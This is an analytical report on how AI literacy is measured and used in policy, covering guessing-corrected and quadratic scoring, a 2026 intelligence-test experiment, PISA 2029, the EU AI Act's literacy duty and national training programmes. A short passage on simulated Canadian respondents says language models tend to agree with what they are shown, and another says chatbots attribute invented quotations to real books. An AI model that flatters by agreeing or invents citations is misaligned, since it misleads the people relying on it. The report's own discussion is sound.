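Scoring "don't know" as zero penalizes cautious people, and leaving the option out makes everyone's score depend partly on luck. A third approach is to let people skip a question and give them 1/k of a mark for it, where k is the number of options, because a blind guess earns that much on average. Suppose Rosa and Emil each know four answers out of ten, and the other six questions have four options each. If Emil skips those six, he scores 4 + 6 × ¼ = 5.5, which is also Rosa's expected score if she guesses. This rule still gives too few marks to people who skip questions on which they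 could have ruled out an option or two.

Two-option questions are quick to write and to answer, but lucky guesses can have a large effect on the scores. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes a quiz by the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, which put 20 true-or-false questions to 1,547 American adults. Passing took 12 right answers, and 16% of them passed. Someone guessing at random on every question would pass 25% of the time. Since the adults did worse than that, many of them must have believed things that aren't true or declined to answer. With four options per question, a random guesser would reach 12 about once in a thousand attempts.

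Giving a multiple-choice question four options helps only if the wrong ones are plausible. If two of them are obviously wrong, the question has two options in practice. Coming up with three plausible mistakes about AI is the slowest part of writing the question.

### Checking for bias and keeping questions current

Researchers can check a question for differential item functioning by comparing how groups with similar scores on the other questions answer it. Suppose that, among people who got five of the other seven questions right, 70% of men but 55% of women know what a chatbot's temperature setting does, and that the gap is similar at other scores. Then answers to that question probably depend on something besides AI literacy.

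The check needs hundreds of people from each group. It also compares each question only with the rest of the test, so if every question favours men, none will stand out. The best protection is a deliberate mix of topics, like the balanced question sets that Kraft and Dolan propose for politics.

Questions also go out of date. The YouGov experiment on political knowledge counted "Rishi Sunak" as the correct answer to who is Britain's prime minister, and he left office in July 2024. Questions about what chatbots can't do may expire even faster. The usual remedy is to replace part of the test in each wave and keep the rest, so that old and new scores can be compared. Designers must keep the repeated questions secret and watch for ones that have become easier because the world changed. They also need to draft many spare questions, since many drafts may be rejected. AICOS kept 51 of its 282 candidates.

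### Scoring by degrees of belief

All the rules so far make people commit to one answer or none. Since the 1960s, statisticians have proposed letting people divide their belief over the options, so that someone who has narrowed the choice to two can report exactly that. The score has to make honesty pay, and the best-known formula that does so is the quadratic scoring rule:

score = 2 × (belief in the right answer) − (sum of the squared beliefs)

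Beliefs are proportions that add up to 1. On a question with four options, the rule works out as follows.

| What the person believes | What the person reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Everything on it | 1 |
| Has narrowed it to two | Half on each | 0.5 |
| Has narrowed it to two | Everything on one of them | 0 |
| Has no idea | A quarter on each | 0.25 |
| Has no idea | Everything on one option | −0.5 |
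| Is sure of a wrong answer | Everything on it | −1 |

The figure of −0.5 comes from scoring 1 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest of the time. More generally, if a person's real beliefs are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the reported ones are r₁, r₂ and so on, the score to expect is

Σp² − Σ(p − r)²

The first term depends only on what the person believes. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the person reports that belief.

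If Emil knows four answers out of ten and spreads his belief evenly across the options on the rest, he scores 4 + 6 × 0.25 = 5.5. Rosa, who knows the same four and stakes everything on a guess for each of the others, can expect 4 − 6 × 0.5 = 1. The rule turns her advantage into an expected deficit of 4.5 points, which she could avoid by admitting that she is guessing. Because a person who knows nothing can score 0.25 per question, researchers should subtract 0.25 from the average score and divide the result by 0.75. Emil's average of 0.55 then becomes 0.4, the share of answers he knows.

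### The 2026 experiment

Glenn Harrison, Don Ross and Todd Swarthout applied this rule to an intelligence test in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in early 2026. The test has 36 puzzles of increasing difficulty, each with eight pictures, one of which completes a pattern. People moved sliders to divide 80 tokens among the pictures, while the screen showed what each picture would pay if it were the right one. The researchers added a fixed sum so that nobody could lose money. Putting all 80 tokens on the right picture paid $2, putting all 80 on a wrong one paid nothing, and putting ten on each paid $1.13 whichever picture was right.

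They randomly assigned undergraduates at Georgia State University to different versions of the test. One group of 55 took it on paper for a flat $5. Another group of 82 (92 in one passage of the paper) had 80 tokens. A group of 95 took the test on screen for the same prizes as the 80-token group but had only one token, so they had to commit to one picture. Two more groups, one with a single token and one with 80, did the puzzles in scrambled order.

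Paying people for right answers raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points over the paper version. Giving them 80 tokens instead of one did not raise accuracy, measured as the share of tokens on the right picture, but it raised the share of the possible money they earned by 17.5 points.

On paper, women did worse than men. When correct answers earned money but people still had to choose one picture, women improved, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers report that women did better than men with 80 tokens, and that there was also a significant effect for women in the scrambled version. They conclude that "women are more intelligent than men".

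That conclusion depends on treating earnings as intelligence. Someone with no idea of the answer earns 25 cents on average by staking a single token, and $1.13 by spreading 80 tokens evenly. The new format therefore adds 44 percentage points to their share of possible earnings on each puzzle where they spread their tokens this way. Someone who did so on 14 of the 36 puzzles would gain about 17 points overall without solving any more of them. Harrison and colleagues note that most of the gain came in the last dozen puzzles, which were the hardest.

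Women may therefore have benefited because they were more willing to admit they didn't know an answer. The researchers say they can't tell whether women were less sure or more willing to say so, and they regard knowing when one is unsure as part of intelligence. That definition is defensible, but most readers will take "more intelligent" to mean something else. The results by sex also show how changing the format affected each group's earnings, and the group that gains more does not necessarily end up ahead. Cremieux (2026), in the blog post *Are Girls Smarter Than Boys?*, calls the study "not a very good paper", which seems about right for the headline but too harsh on the method.

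### One question about inflation

The evidence on financial literacy is thinner. Between 2013 and 2016, the researchers asked 776 undergraduates how much purchasing power $100 in a savings account would have after a year of 1% interest and 2% inflation. The right answer is $99.02 (100 × 1.01/1.02). Students answered by spreading tokens over ranges of dollar amounts and could win up to $50.

Women's average answer was slightly further from $99.02 than men's. Harrison and colleagues dismiss the difference because it is tiny next to the spread of the answers, and they warn against confusing the precision of an average with the precision of people's beliefs. But a wide spread of beliefs doesn't settle whether men and women differ on average. The paper's abstract says women are "more literate" than men, but this one question can't support that, because women did no better on it.

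The individual answers are more useful. One student put every token on the right range, another clearly didn't know and spread tokens widely, and a third put every token on a wrong range. The second and third students would get the same mark on an ordinary quiz. The researchers worry most about the third, who would see no need for advice, whereas the second would probably look for some. Anyone planning AI training would want to know how many people of each kind there are.

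### Could a survey use it?

Money is the biggest obstacle. Few national surveys could pay for each answer, and the researchers distrust unpaid answers, though they accept that others may not. Without payment, the quadratic rule is only an instruction. People who misunderstand it or ignore it out of habit would lose marks for that rather than for ignorance.

Even when money is at stake, the rule gives people little reason to report their exact beliefs. Someone who believes one option is 70% likely to be correct and the other three 10% each loses only 0.02 on average, or two cents in the experiment, by reporting 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

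Attitudes to risk can also distort the answers, because a person who dislikes risk will spread tokens more evenly than their beliefs warrant. This probably had little effect here, because people mostly put all their tokens on one picture for the easy puzzles and spread them evenly for the hard ones, and neither pattern depends on attitudes to risk. For beliefs in between, researchers must either measure each person's attitude to risk (these students made 30 choices between lotteries) or pay in lottery tickets, which takes more explaining.

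Some test specialists also object that two people who put the same probability on the right answer can get different scores. If both put 70% on the right answer, a person who puts 20% and 10% on two wrong ones scores 0.86, while a person who puts 30% on a single wrong one scores 0.82. A logarithmic rule avoids this by scoring only the probability put on the right answer, but its penalty is unlimited for anyone who puts 0% there.

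Time is another problem. The 36 puzzles took 45 minutes on average, or 75 seconds each. Questions about AI need less thought, but sliders for every option would still be slow on a phone screen and impossible in a telephone interview.

### Certainty ratings

A survey can get part of the benefit by asking people for one answer and how sure they are of it. In the YouGov experiment, Robert Vidigal of Vanderbilt University gave 2,161 Americans six political questions. Half answered multiple-choice questions and then rated their certainty. The other half judged whether statements were definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. Some people in each half could also choose "don't know".

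In the multiple-choice version, offering "don't know" widened men's lead from 0.06 to 0.18. In the true-or-false version, men led by 0.80 whether or not "don't know" was available, averaging about 2.0 to women's 1.2. Vidigal calls this more equitable, but it shows only that the gap was stable. The true-or-false format seems to give less credit for a right answer that a person is unsure of, which favours confident people. Vidigal also predicted that this format would make women's use of "don't know" more like men's, but the gap was wider. Women gave 0.85 "don't know" answers on average and men 0.56, compared with 0.65 and 0.45 in the multiple-choice version.

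The format did discourage cheating. Code in the web page recorded when people left the survey window, and the average number of questions on which a person did so fell from 0.64 to 0.37. (Vidigal says that look-ups "more than halved", but these averages show a fall of about two fifths.) Discouraging cheating matters for an AI quiz because respondents can ask a chatbot for the answers. The code can't detect someone using a second device.

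A test can fix the scoring problem by counting right answers and certainty separately. Test-takers can report their certainty on a slider from 25%, labelled "just guessing", to 100%, and researchers can assume that the rest of their belief is split evenly among the other three options. Under the quadratic rule, someone who admits to guessing scores 0.25 whether right or wrong, while someone who is 60% sure scores 0.79 if right and −0.15 if wrong. The even-split assumption undervalues people who have narrowed the choice to two options. They would average 0.33 with the slider and 0.5 with the full method, which asks for a probability for each option.

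### Invented terms

Another easy check is to ask people how familiar they are with a list of terms, some of which don't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) used 150 items, such as names, events, books and products, 30 of which they had invented. Students rated each from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

The researchers scored the ratings like a deepfake test, counting a claim to know a real item as a hit and a claim to know an invented one as a false alarm. The same list therefore gives a measure of knowledge, much like d′, and a separate measure of the tendency to claim familiarity. In a small first trial with 44 students, the knowledge measure correlated at 0.48 with an IQ test, and the tendency to overclaim correlated at 0.40 with how much the students thought they knew. Both measures were fairly stable over eight weeks (0.76 and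 0.80).

The overclaiming measure remained valid when the researchers warned people that some items were fake. A public survey can therefore tell respondents about the fake items, and it should if people are to trust the results.

A list of AI terms that includes a few invented ones would still measure vocabulary rather than skill. It also couldn't establish that any one person exaggerates, because someone who claims to know an invented term may have confused it with something similar. Designers would have to search for each invented term before every survey wave to check that it hadn't come into use, since companies often coin AI jargon.

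### PISA 2029

The largest planned direct test of AI literacy is the new media and AI literacy part of PISA 2029, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds. The Australian Council for Educational Research will run the survey in more than 90 countries and economies. The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy* gives 2028 for the field trial and 2029 for the main survey. The PISA 2025 results were due in September 2026, so if the 2029 results take as long, they will appear in the autumn of 2030.

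The *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment* slides describe a one-hour test and a six-minute questionnaire for students. The draft framework by Vargas-Madriz and colleagues divides media and AI literacy into finding and using content, analysing and evaluating it, creating it, taking part and collaborating, and acting ethically. In one short task, students decide when they would use a chatbot. In a longer one, "Lateral Reading", they compare sources, check an author's expertise and funding, or run a reverse image search to find where a photograph came from.

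The questionnaire asks about attitudes to AI, lessons on AI at school and steps to protect privacy. The OECD thus uses self-reports for things that people can report and tasks for skills. This is the right approach, but few existing AI literacy scales are designed this way.

The design combines media literacy with AI literacy, so a student who is good at checking sources could do well while understanding little about AI, and a single score would hide this. It is also slow. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports that the OECD will revise its descriptions of skill levels after the pilot and field trial, so tasks that work in the 2028 trial will be at least two years old when the results come out.

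A smaller study, ICILS, will test AI skills sooner. IEA (2025), which runs this test of digital skills, describes plans to add AI tasks to the 2028 round for 13- and 14-year-olds. The tasks will be part of the computational thinking section, which was optional for countries in 2023 and will be compulsory for all participants. Neither study covers adults, so a national survey of adults would need its own set of test questions.

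### A short battery for a national survey

The following battery would take about 12 minutes online.

| Part | What people do | Scoring | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Rate their skill with AI tools from 1 to 5, before anything else | Reported separately, never added to the test score | Shows who feels able to use AI |
| Word list | Say which of ten AI terms they know, after a warning that some are invented (three are) | Real terms claimed, and invented terms claimed | Shows which groups overclaim |
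| Eight questions | Choose one of four options, then say how sure they are, from 25% to 100% | Right answers, corrected for guessing; wrong answers given with 80% certainty or more | Measures knowledge and finds confident mistakes |
| Own estimate | Guess how many of the eight they got right | Estimate compared with score, by group | Shows overconfidence in the same units as the test |
| One task | Decide whether a story or a chatbot's answer is accurate, using four short web pages | Right verdict, and whether they opened the useful page | Shows what people do |

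The eight questions would include two each on how AI works, how to use it, how to judge its output, and privacy and fairness. A question on judging output might read, "A chatbot gives you a quotation, with a book title and page number. How can you best find out whether it is real?" The options would be to ask the chatbot if it is sure, ask it for a longer quotation, check that the book exists, or look at the cited page. Checking that the book exists is tempting but insufficient, because chatbots sometimes attribute invented quotations to real books.

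The questions have no "don't know" option because people can choose "just guessing" on the slider without losing a mark. Anyone who skips a question gets a quarter of a mark. In the first wave, a random half of the sample should see "not sure" as a fifth option and no slider, to measure the effect of caution.

The main score should be the number of right answers rather than the belief score, because respondents aren't paid to report their beliefs carefully. Researchers can then use the certainty ratings to see which groups make confident mistakes, without confidence affecting the measure of knowledge.

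The self-rating costs little to collect, and it lets researchers compare self-ratings with test scores across the general public, which small studies can't do. Paulhus and Harms (2004) report that self-ratings of intelligence rarely correlate above 0.25 with test scores among college students, or above 0.40 in the general population. Researchers have mostly compared self-ratings of AI literacy with test scores among students, teachers and online volunteers, so the correlation may be somewhat higher in the general public.

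If scores typically vary by two questions from person to person, a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be enough for the battery to measure the gap between the sexes to within about 0.2 of a question. The battery would be too unreliable for judging individuals. The 11 questions that the Kentucky engineering students answered had a reliability of 0.53, and eight similar ones would have about 0.45. An employer would need about 50 such questions to reach 0.84.

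## Which AI literacy policies rest on self-reports?

Some governments use self-reports to show that people need help with AI, but few use them to judge whether the help worked. Most count how many people took a course, which doesn't show what anyone learned.

Policymakers can use self-reports to warn of a problem ("only a quarter of us have had any training"), to choose who gets help (by offering courses to people who call themselves beginners), or to judge whether help worked (by asking participants afterwards how skilled they feel). Warning of a problem requires only a roughly correct national average. Choosing who gets help requires answers that rank people correctly. Judging a course requires answers that rise only when skill rises, but people who have just finished a course may feel more confident whether or not they learned much.

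| Policy | Use of self-reports | How success is counted |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty on employers (Article 4 of the AI Act) | None required, though employers may ask staff what they know | Records of training |
| EU digital skills target | Judging progress | Share of people who report certain online activities |
| Canada's AI for All | Raising the alarm | Students and teachers reached, businesses using AI |
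| Ofcom's media literacy work (UK) | Raising the alarm, alongside practical questions | Interviews and surveys of partners, among other evidence |
| UK training for 10 million workers | None reported | Workers trained |
| US executive order on AI education | None reported | Apprenticeship numbers |
| China's compulsory AI lessons | None reported | Pupils enrolled |

### The European Union's duty on employers

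Only the EU has a binding, economy-wide duty on AI literacy, according to Interface's think-tank brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among staff and others operating AI on their behalf.

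In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the duty on employers and merely having public authorities encourage AI literacy, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' page *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament rejected that in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" literacy instead. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, closely follows Parliament's wording. It requires employers to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

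The preamble justifies the softer wording with reports from "stakeholders" and data on the burden of compliance, particularly for smaller firms. It cites no evidence of how much staff know about AI. Lawmakers relied on a kind of self-report in which employers described their own difficulties.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy* page of questions and answers, written in 2025 for the stricter version of Article 4, says the article does not require employers to measure employees' knowledge. Employers need no certificate, and an internal record of training and other guidance is enough. The amended law gives them even less reason to test staff, because they no longer have a "sufficient" level to prove.

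Yet on the same page, the Commission tells employers to consider how much each person already knows and what else they should know. Employers can test people or ask them, and asking is cheaper. Article 4 therefore allows employers to choose trainees by self-rating but doesn't require it. The Commission also accepts that people with a degree or experience in AI development will normally need no further training, depending on the tool and their qualification. A degree is better evidence than a self-rating, but a programmer may know little about the legal duties that come with a recruitment system.

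National authorities enforce the duty. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* guidance recommends that organisations record the type, content and length of each measure and who took part. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the measures met their objectives but does not specify how, so an employer could use a test, a feedback form or a manager's impression.

The Commission also publishes examples of organisations' AI literacy programmes. According to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*, the collection has more than 40 entries, which the EU's AI Office gathered through two surveys. Organisations describe their own programmes. The Commission checks the entries for transparency and reliability but doesn't evaluate the programmes, so the collection can give employers ideas for courses but can't show which courses work.

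Interface suggests sorting workers into three tiers. People with only general exposure to AI would need a record of awareness training, and regular users would need records of training on the systems they use. Only those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would need a documented assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year. Interface also suggests using proportionate assessments more widely, since a completion record shows only that training took place. In the downloadable version of its brief, Interface adds that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires.

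A good argument against making every employer test its staff now is that existing tests mostly suit students or the general public, and researchers have seldom compared people's scores with how well they work with AI. A compulsory test that didn't predict safer work would add cost without protecting anybody. The argument is weaker for people who oversee high-risk systems, because the AI Act separately requires their employers to make sure they have enough training to handle those systems. An employer could test them on the actual system, for example by checking how many of its past mistakes they catch.

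### The EU digital skills indicator

The EU uses self-reports to judge progress in digital skills more broadly. It wants at least 80% of people aged 16 to 74 to have at least basic digital skills by 2030. Eurostat, its statistical office, tracks this with the digital skills indicator, which it calculates from people's answers to a household survey on internet use.

Eurostat measures digital skills through self-reports, not a test. Respondents say which of a list of activities they have done recently, such as looking for health information, sending email, using a word processor, restricting access to their location or installing an app. Eurostat sorts the activities into five areas, which are information, communication, content creation, safety and problem-solving. Anyone who reports at least one activity in every area counts as having at least basic skills, as about 56% of people did in 2023.

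People can report what they have done more reliably than how skilled they are, but these reports don't show how well they did it. Someone who looks up a symptom and believes the first advertisement gets the same credit as someone who compares several medical websites. The indicator can also rise without anyone becoming more skilled. If a bank closes its branches, customers who had reported no problem-solving activity may start banking online and count as having basic skills in problem solving, even if they would still fall for a fake message from the bank.

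The same method would work poorly for AI, because people who use chatbots more don't necessarily know more about AI, and many don't notice the AI in other products.

Eurostat's method is cheap enough to repeat often. The OECD's adult skills survey tests problem-solving directly, but its first two rounds were about a decade apart. A government that wants to know by 2030 whether its courses are working can't wait that long. But it could give a short test to a small random part of the household sample to check whether people who report an activity can do it well.

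### Canada's AI for All

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, launched the country's new AI strategy on 4 June 2026. He said that all Canadians should be able to use AI "safely and with confidence" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). People can report in a survey whether they feel confident, but finding out whether they use AI safely would take a test or a record of their mistakes.

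*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises free AI literacy training for everyone. As cause for concern, it cites a study by the accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy. In the study, 24% of Canadians reported any AI training, fewer than four in ten said they had moderate or high knowledge of AI, and fewer than half believed they could use AI tools effectively.

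The 24% is probably about right, because most people can say whether they have attended a course, although they may disagree on whether a short video counts. The other two figures are less reliable because they are self-ratings. A country can rank low on those because its people know less or because they describe themselves more modestly, and the ranking doesn't show which.

Das, Leduc and Guha note that Canadians scored above the average of participating OECD countries on tests of related skills, namely literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. These results don't contradict Canada's 44th-place ranking, because the tests did not cover AI and the two studies compared different sets of countries. But they make it risky to treat the ranking as a measure of what Canadians can do.

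The strategy calls low literacy and low trust the "binding constraints" on wider use of AI. But it also reports that 78% of businesses not using AI don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. Some of their managers may know too little to spot an opportunity, but others may be right that AI would not help much, and training would not change their minds.

The basic training under AI for All is open to everyone, and the government directs extra effort at groups such as new post-secondary students, schoolteachers, people in rural and northern regions, and women in jobs that AI is likely to disrupt early. It chose these groups by their place in education, where they live or their exposure to AI, not by self-ratings.

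The government mostly measures success by how many people it reaches. It wants to reach 1 million entry-level post-secondary students with AI literacy content, train more than 3,000 teachers and give every post-secondary student access to AI agents. Existing programmes do the same. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, one of three national AI institutes, says it has reached more than 1,000 teachers in over 400 schools, supporting lessons for more than 60,000 students. The strategy's list of outcomes and its chapter on skills don't mention any test of what people learn.

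The strategy also aims to raise the share of businesses that have adopted AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Businesses can report adoption fairly reliably. But a company whose staff paste customers' records into a chatbot would count towards the 60% just as much as one whose staff know not to.

Das, Leduc and Guha tried to predict how different adults would respond to the strategy. They had GPT-5-mini, a language model, simulate 3,200 people using profiles from the Canadian part of the OECD survey, and each simulated person rated 20 of the strategy's policies. For support, 99.5% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale, but for how well the policies would improve adults' AI literacy, only 36% were. Simulated people who had never used a digital device rated the personal benefit in the upper half 12% of the time.

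This is not evidence of what Canadians think, and the researchers don't claim it is. Language models tend to agree with what they are shown, which may explain the near-unanimous support. The doubt about who will benefit is still a reasonable hypothesis, and the government could check it by recording the age, education and digital experience of the people who take the courses.

### What Ofcom learned from practical questions

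Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has a duty to promote and research media literacy. Its annual survey asks people how confident they are online and gives them practical questions, so it offers the best official comparison of confidence and performance.

The latest figures are in Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). Ofcom surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over between September and November 2025, through online panels and face-to-face interviews. 89% were confident online, but fewer were confident about recognising advertising (81%) or judging whether information is accurate (72%). When Ofcom showed internet users a scam email, 82% chose a safe response.

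The share fell from 88% in 2022 to 86% in 2023, 83% in the previous round and 82% in the latest. Ofcom describes this year's trends as indicative because it changed its methods, so the latest one-point fall means little, but the six-point decline since 2022 is harder to dismiss.

The closest comparison between confidence and ability is on advertising. Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest look at the UK’s media lives* reports that in the previous round, only 51% of people could tell that the top results of a Google search were sponsored links. The gap between this figure and the 81% who feel confident about recognising advertising suggests that many people overrate themselves, although one screenshot can't represent every kind of advert.

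No age group did best on every practical question. People over 65 did better than 16- to 24-year-olds at spotting the sponsored links (59% against 37%) and better than 25- to 34-year-olds at responding to the scam email (92% against 70%). But in the latest round, 16- to 24-year-olds were the best at recognising a fake social media profile (88%). People aged 25 to 34 and 35 to 44 were the most likely to misjudge it (17% and 15%), although Ofcom describes both groups as highly active online.

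The scam question is partly a self-report, since people say what they would do, and they may be more careful in a survey than when they are reading email in a hurry. People can also pass it by being suspicious of everything. Someone who deletes every message from their bank, including the genuine ones, would pass, just as a viewer who calls every video fake catches every deepfake. Adding a genuine email would show how much of the older group's lead comes from skill.

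The gap was much larger in an earlier round, from 2022. According to Research Live's *Millions ‘unaware’ of internet misinformation*, 69% of adults were confident they could identify misinformation, but only 22% could pick out the telltale signs in a genuine post without making a mistake. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the figures were 74% and 11%.

The two thirds of confident adults who failed were not necessarily wrong about themselves, because a person can be confident without expecting a perfect score. For example, someone who judges each sign correctly three times out of four could reasonably feel confident, but if a post had five signs, they would get all five right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

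Self-ratings are also somewhat informative in Ofcom's full 2026 report, which finds that people who are confident in particular skills tend to show more reliable critical judgement. AI literacy research shows a similar pattern, as answers about specific skills or habits seem more useful than a general claim to be good with technology.

Ofcom's published findings on AI itself cover only how confident people feel. ISPreview, a British news site about internet services, quotes them as showing that 44% of adults feel confident about spotting AI-generated content and 31% are unsure or neutral. Experiments on deepfakes have found that such confidence is a very weak predictor of how well people detect them. Ofcom could test this skill by adding a few real and AI-made images to its existing questions, although it would have to replace the images often.

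Ofcom uses its survey mainly to describe the problem and give context for its work with schools, charities and companies. The midpoint evaluation of its three-year media literacy strategy relied on different evidence. Ofcom reports that the evaluator's sources included 33 stakeholder interviews and two surveys of Ofcom's network of more than 700 individuals and organisations. Partners can report reliably on whether Ofcom helped them, but they are less able to say whether the public got better at recognising scams. Any change in the national survey would also be hard to attribute to Ofcom, because most people never take part in its programmes.

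### Counting learners in the United States, China and Britain

In April 2025 the US president signed an executive order to promote AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships. Interface points out that the order doesn't require employers to take part. The order requires the Labor Department to set growth goals for AI-related apprenticeships, so that part of the policy measures the number of places. It also created a national AI competition that judges the work of students who choose to enter.

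China gives schools much less choice. In May 2025 its Ministry of Education required primary and secondary schools to teach AI in stages, and that autumn cities began to make the lessons compulsory. Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million students. Because every pupil must attend, self-ratings can't influence who gets the lessons. But enrolment figures don't measure whether the lessons worked, and Interface mentions no test of the pupils. The OECD's planned PISA 2029 assessment of 15-year-olds could provide one for the countries that take part.

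Policy advice elsewhere sometimes relies on very small self-report surveys. Keyrouz (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, recommends practical AI literacy teaching in Lebanon after surveying 36 students and interviewing four. All 36 said they had recently seen content they suspected was false, manipulated or made by AI. Keyrouz cautions that suspecting something isn't the same as confirming it, and that the students don't represent the country. Their answers about what they do next are more useful, with 64% saying they usually ignore suspicious content and 17% saying they report it. These answers point to a need for lessons on how to check and report posts, however good the students are at spotting fakes.

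Providers of open online courses also tend to count learners. Finland's *Elements of AI*, a free course that began in 2018, set out to reach 1% of EU citizens and has had more than two million enrolments worldwide. Enrolment figures don't measure how many people finished the course or what they learned.

The UK's workforce programme goes further by checking the courses. In January 2026, the government and partners including Google, Microsoft and IBM raised their target from 7.5 million to 10 million workers trained by 2030. Skills England, the government's skills agency, has set a benchmark for what AI courses should teach, and a free website offers short courses that meet it. Workers who complete them earn a government-backed digital badge, which is meant to show employers that they are competent.

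The benchmark assesses the course rather than the worker, so someone who clicked through the slides can earn the same badge as someone who learned to check a chatbot's sources. Interface recommends that the EU hold off on certificates until researchers have validated a measure of AI literacy, because an early certificate could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. The UK could still test its badge by giving the same short performance task to a random sample of badge-holders and to similar workers who have signed up but not yet started.

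## Do self-reports send protection to the wrong people?

Self-reports probably do send protection to the wrong people if the protection is a skills course and the organisers choose participants by their self-ratings. This would miss at least two thirds of the people who know least. But nobody seems to have checked this on a real AI literacy programme, so it is an inference from weak correlations. It also assumes that people need protection because they lack skill, which is true of only some dangers.

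### The argument

People's ratings of their own AI literacy are only weakly related to their test scores, and some groups rate themselves lower than equally skilled people in other groups. The argument is that if organisers offer help to people with low self-ratings, or wait for people to ask, many places will go to capable but cautious people. Confident people who lack the skill will not take part.

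*Building Resilience to Misinformation* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the final version of a new media literacy scale on 999 adults in the United States and Singapore, a larger and broader sample than most AI literacy studies have. Participants rated themselves on 18 statements, answered 16 test questions and judged whether 16 news posts were real or fake. Those who regularly used more social media platforms rated themselves higher but scored lower on the test. A programme that relied on self-ratings would tend to skip these people, although they probably see more false posts than most.

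The test also predicted who would be fooled far better than the self-ratings did. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the test judged about one more post correctly, compared with about a fifth of a post for people one standard deviation higher on the self-ratings. The paper's regression coefficients, 0.336 for the test and 0.306 for the self-ratings, cannot be compared directly because the first is per correct answer on a 16-question test and the second is per point on a five-point scale.

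Self-ratings predicted performance nearly as well as the test did on another task, in which participants looked up obscure facts such as the name of Croatia's prime minister. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the self-ratings gave about 5% more right answers, compared with 7% for the test. Self-ratings may therefore be good enough for identifying people who struggle to look things up, but poor for identifying people who believe false stories.

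### How many of the least skilled would a programme reach?

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and a course with 2,000 places, and it offers them to the fifth of adults with the lowest self-ratings. It wants to reach the 2,000 with the least skill. If self-ratings and skill both follow bell curves, the bottom fifth of each lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below the average, and the share of the least skilled that the course reaches is

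P(rating < −0.84, given that skill < −0.84)

The share of the intended people that the rule reaches depends only on the correlation between self-reported and measured literacy. With a correlation of 0, the rule is equivalent to choosing people at random and reaches 20% of them. The lowest and highest correlations that Zhang and colleagues found among Taiwanese teachers, 0.07 and 0.24, give 23% and 30%. These percentages are calculated, and nobody has observed them in a real programme.

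Dividing the correlations by the square root of the test's reliability corrects for measurement error in the test. The lowest reliability for any part of the test, 0.63, gives the largest correction the study supports and raises the correlations to 0.09 and 0.30. The self-ratings need no such correction, because the town has to choose people by the ratings they actually give.

| How the town fills the 2,000 places | Least skilled people reached | Share of the least skilled |
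|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 400 | 20% |
| Lowest self-ratings, uncorrected | 460 to 600 | 23% to 30% |
| Lowest self-ratings, corrected for errors in the test | 470 to 660 | 24% to 33% |
| Lowest scores on an eight-question test (reliability 0.45) | 1,080 | 54% |
| Lowest scores on the Taiwanese teachers' test (reliability 0.86) | 1,580 | 79% |

Most of the misallocated course places go to people who need them less. With the uncorrected correlations, between 37% and 46% of people on the course would have above-average skill, compared with 50% under a lottery.

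Self-ratings may be more accurate among the general public than among teachers, because skill varies more in a wider population. But even a correlation of 0.40, about the highest that researchers usually find between self-ratings and test scores for intelligence, would bring the share reached to only 38%.

The table's rows for the tests overstate how well they work, because they treat skill as whatever the test measures. In the GLAT experiment with 83 healthcare students, test scores had an estimated effect of 0.22 on performance in a task with a chatbot. If we treat that effect as a correlation, which is a rough approximation, choosing people by GLAT score would reach about 29% of those who did worst on the task. That is no better than the self-rating rule does in the table, though task performance is a harder target and the task was itself a noisy measure. By the same calculation, choosing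 people by self-rated ChatGPT skill would reach 14%, fewer than a lottery would, although the estimated effect was too uncertain to rule out zero.

A knowledge test is clearly better than self-reports at finding people who lack knowledge, but it is less certain to be much better at finding people who will use AI badly.

### When one group rates itself lower

If men and women in the town were equally skilled, but women rated themselves 0.3 standard deviations lower on average, women would get about 60% of the places. The gap is assumed for this example, though studies of internet skills and of adult proficiency tests both found gaps in this direction.

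This would help the least skilled women and hurt the least skilled men. With a correlation of 0.24 within each sex, the course would reach 35% of the least skilled women and 25% of the least skilled men. With a correlation of 0.07, it would reach 27% and 18%. At the lower correlation, a lottery would reach more of the least skilled men.

Self-reports can lead to the same kind of mistake about age groups. In Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), 78% of internet users over 65 said they knew that algorithms tailor what people see online, compared with 85% of all internet users. An organiser who relied on these claims would send more over-65s on a course about how search engines and social media work. But over-65s were much better than 16- to 24-year-olds at recognising sponsored search results.

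Familiarity with deepfakes is no better a guide to who needs help. The Daily Herald (2026), a Utah newspaper, reports that researchers at Utah Valley University found no correlation between people's familiarity with deepfakes and their ability to identify them. Utah Valley University (2026) describes a more realistic set-up than most, in which participants did not know at the start that they might see altered videos.

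### A college that let students choose

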